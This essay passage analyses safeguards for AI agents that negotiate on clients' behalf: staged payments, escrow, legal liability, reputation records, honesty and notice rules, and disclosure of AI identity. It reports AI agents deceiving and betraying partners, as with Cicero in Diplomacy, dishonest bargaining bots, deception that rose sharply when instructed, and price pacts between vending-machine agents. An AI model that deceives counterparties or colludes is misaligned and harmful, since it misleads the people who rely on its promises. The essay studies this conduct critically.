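The payoffs also made loyalty worthwhile. Mutual cooperation earned each player 30 points and mutual defection 17, while a player who defected against a cooperating partner earned 37. By the formula for breaking an alliance, cooperation is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least (37 − 30) / (37 − 17), or 0.35, and the actual chance was 0.8. A defector gained 7 points once and risked losing 13 in each later round, of which there would be four on average. The experiment therefore shows that people cooperate with a talking machine when betrayal is likely to lose them points. It does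 not show what they do when betrayal could win them the game, as it could for a Diplomacy player about to take an eighteenth supply centre.

The measured effect of chat may also be slightly misleading, because the two groups that chatted with the AI were in Lancaster and the group without chat was in Birmingham. Anwar and Georgalos don't expect the location to matter, since both laboratories recruit similar students.

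These experiments suggest that agents are most at risk when they are generous and cannot respond to bad treatment. Talking helps protect them, as does a credible prospect of losing future cooperation for mistreating them. The safeguards below are meant to protect either the agent's client or the person on the other side.

### Exchanging in stages

Two parties can divide a deal into small steps so that neither gains much by cheating at any one of them. Suppose a buyer's agent orders parts for $10,000. If the buyer pays everything in advance, the supplier can keep the $10,000 and deliver nothing. If the buyer instead pays $1,000 before each of ten deliveries, the buyer can lose at most $1,000.

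Suppose each delivery costs the supplier $700 and earns a $300 profit. A supplier who keeps the first payment and sends nothing saves $700 but loses $2,700 in profit on the other nine deliveries. By the eighth payment, only two later deliveries remain, worth $600 in profit, so the supplier gains $100 by cheating.

A buyer who foresees this won't pay for the eighth delivery in advance, and by backward induction the whole arrangement can fail. The usual remedy is the prospect of another order, so staged deals work better between parties who expect to keep dealing with each other.

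The evidence from people is encouraging but limited. In Andreoni and Samuelson's experiment, starting small raised earnings but seldom led to lasting cooperation.

Splitting a deal into stages also fails when the valuable part can't be divided. In the conquest game, two allies could exchange support one troop at a time, but they couldn't divide the attack that completes one player's goal.

### Contracts and escrow

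An enforceable contract changes the players' incentives by penalizing a breach, rather than relying on trust. In escrow, each party leaves a deposit with a neutral third party, who returns it if the depositor keeps the agreement and otherwise gives it to the victim.

The deposit has to be larger than the gain from cheating. In the earlier example of an alliance whose enemy is nearly beaten, an attack was worth 9 points and loyalty 6. If the third party could always prove a breach, a deposit of more than 3 points would make loyalty better. If it could prove only half of breaches, the deposit would have to be more than 6 points.

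Kramár and colleagues' Diplomacy programs did much better when they could make binding agreements. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that a future version of their game could ban players from breaking deals or take troops from those who do, but they haven't tested either option.

A contract works only for promises that somebody can check. To measure reliability in the conquest game, the researchers told GPT-5.2 to pick out the agreements in each conversation and to record a promise of support only if the player stated a number of troops, so an assurance such as "I have your back" didn't count. A third party holding a deposit would also have difficulty judging whether a vague promise had been kept, and an agent could use vague language to avoid committing itself.

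Whoever holds the deposit must also have nothing to gain by keeping it, a condition that Gemini's "alliance bank" did not meet.

Enforcement can also hold agents to bad agreements, such as the price pacts between the vending-machine agents. Any system that enforces agents' promises therefore needs a way to refuse illegal ones.

### Who has to honour an agent's promise

When an AI agent makes a commercial agreement, the law generally holds the person or company using it responsible, because software can't own property or pay damages. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows two parties' programs to form a contract even if nobody reviewed what the programs did.

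A company may also be liable for false information that its AI agent gives. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

These rules don't make every promise by an agent enforceable. An assurance of future cooperation, for example, may be too vague to form a contract. It is also less clear whether a client must honour a bargain its agent made against instructions, particularly if the other side had reason to suspect a mistake.

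### Lasting identities and records

An agent could keep one identity across negotiations, and others could check its record of kept and broken promises. Breaking a promise would then damage its reputation.

In the conquest game, agents that kept one partner throughout honoured 77.0% of their agreements, compared with 70.6% for the others. O'Neill and colleagues take this as a sign that repeated dealings make agents more reliable. But these agents were instructed to return to their partner every turn "regardless of circumstances", so they may have been following an order to be loyal. A better test would give an agent the same partner without telling it to stay with that partner.

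It is also unclear what an agent's record should describe. Adding one sentence about using deception to the same models' instructions raised the share of negotiations with deception from 21.1% to 83.0%. An agent's good record under one set of instructions is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave under another. Updates cause a similar problem, since successive Claude models behaved very differently towards their rivals and suppliers.

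A record tied to the client would avoid some of these problems, because the client chooses the model and writes the instructions. The client would lose business if its agent cheated. It could still escape its record by opening a new company or account, unless newcomers had to start with small deals or leave a deposit. Those requirements protect others but make it harder for honest newcomers to compete.

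### Requiring agents to be honest

A rule that agents must be honest can mean several things.

| An agent must | What this prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Never promise something it doesn't plan to do | A planned lie | Changing the plan after the promise |
| Also tell the other party when the plan changes | A silent change of mind | Hiding a goal, as Yellow did |
| Also correct any false impression that matters | Almost all deception | Silence only when the other party isn't mistaken |

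Cicero was designed to follow roughly the first rule, but its allies still suffered when it changed its plans. The second rule would have helped the English player who moved a fleet away. The third rule goes much further. If a seller wrongly guessed that a buyer could pay at most $70, the buyer's agent would have to correct the guess and reveal the buyer's limit.

Some evidence suggests that lying gains agents little. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) had language-model agents bargain when one side knew more than the other. The informed agents were systematically dishonest and the uninformed ones somewhat gullible, but the informed agents' dishonesty didn't get them better deals. Training agents to get better deals made them stronger bargainers and less honest. When the researchers trained both sides together, the sellers gained an advantage, and the two sides' total benefit was lower than with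 untrained agents.

A company that trains its negotiating agent only on results may make it dishonest without meaning to. To prevent this, the company would have to include an honesty rule in the training or the instructions, and somebody would have to check that the agent follows it. The agent's operator could compare its messages with its private plan, but the other party normally can't see that plan.

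### Bluffing and loyalty to a client

Some people would object that bargaining has never required complete honesty. Sellers expect buyers to understate their limits, for example by saying they can pay at most $70 when they would pay $100. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers from making false statements of material fact to the other side, but under the official commentary, a client's intentions about an acceptable settlement ordinarily don't count as material facts.

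A client who could bluff in person may feel badly served by an agent that refuses to bluff, especially if the other side's agent is willing to. If the seller would accept $60 and the buyer would pay $100, they have $40 to divide, and an agent that reveals its client's limit may lose nearly all of that to the other side.

Refusing to answer is honest and avoids this, but it can still reveal the client's limit. If everyone knows that an agent can't lie, a buyer whose limit is only $65 will gladly have the agent disclose it, so a seller who gets no answer can guess that the limit is higher. An agent can prevent this only by never discussing limits, even when doing so would help its client.

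A lawyer owes a client loyalty but still can't invent facts, and the same limit can apply to an AI agent that negotiates for someone. Honesty can also help the agent's client, because the other side can rely on what the agent says. In Diplomacy, a player whose promise to leave London alone is believed by England can get help that a known liar can't.

If one model bargains for thousands of clients, a client whose agent lies gets the whole gain, but the resulting distrust falls on everyone whose agent uses that model. Each client may then want permission to lie while preferring that the others be honest. This is a good reason to set one rule for all clients rather than let each client choose.

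The two positions conflict less if the rule treats a client's limit differently from a promise. A seller who hears a bluff about price can refuse, look elsewhere or make a counteroffer, but someone who believes a false promise may send away a fleet, turn down another supplier or pay in advance, and be unable to undo it. The case for strict honesty is strongest for promises and for facts that the other side will act on. Allowing an agent to stay silent about its client's limit protects most of what the client can fairly ask for.

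There is less reason to forbid lying in a game like Diplomacy, where all the players have accepted it. But an agent trained or instructed to play such a game may later handle a real purchase.

### Notice before leaving an agreement

A rule could also require an agent to warn its partner before acting against them. An attack after a clear warning is not a betrayal, and the attacker gains less from it.

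In the earlier example, a surprise attack earned 8 points, a season of alliance 3 and a season of war 1. If a season's notice let the victim bring its armies home, the attack might earn only 4. Loyalty would then be the better choice whenever the chance that the alliance will still matter next season is above 1/3, instead of above 5/7. An alliance against a nearly beaten enemy, where that chance is 0.5, would hold only with the notice rule.

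Notice helps only if it gives the other side time to respond. A message sent seconds before players submit their orders would satisfy a badly written rule without helping anyone. In business, the notice period would have to be long enough for a customer to find another supplier.

A notice rule also brings a new danger, because the partner who receives the warning may attack first. An agent that expects this will prefer to say nothing, as Cicero tended to once it had decided to attack. The rule could reduce the danger by binding both sides to the agreement until the notice period ends, but it would then need enforcement like any other contract. Neither Diplomacy nor the conquest game has a notice rule, so their results can't show how often players would obey one.

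### Disclosing that a party is an AI

Disclosing that an agent is an AI lets a person decide how far to trust it and which of its claims to check. Someone who knows Cicero is a program would not believe its claim that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. But disclosure can also do the agent's client a lot of harm.

In the trust game of Karpus and colleagues, a first player who trusted a person got 70 points about 75% of the time and nothing otherwise, or about 53 points on average. An AI in the same position would have averaged about 24, less than the 30 points it could have had by refusing to trust anyone. If people behave like this, an AI that is known to be one should turn down deals that would be worth making if the other side thought it was a person.

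Karpus and colleagues also cite a 2019 finding that cooperation collapsed once people learned that their partner was a machine. Clients therefore have a motive to hide what their agents are, and a voluntary disclosure rule would disadvantage those who followed it. A mandatory rule would remove the advantage of hiding, but it would still need a way to catch violators.

The newer results suggest that the disadvantage of disclosure can vary. The fair agents of Wang and colleagues and the GPT-5.2 partner of Anwar and Georgalos matched human partners even though participants knew they were AI. In both experiments, the agent could talk, and its cooperation depended on what the person did. A client who wants to be open about using an agent may lose little if the agent can explain a deal and stop helping someone who breaks it.

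A person who knows only that a party is an AI still lacks much of what they would want to know. In the conquest game, the agents told to deceive and those told to keep one partner used the same models, so an "AI" label would not have distinguished them. A more useful disclosure would also include the client's name and what the agent may promise on the client's behalf.
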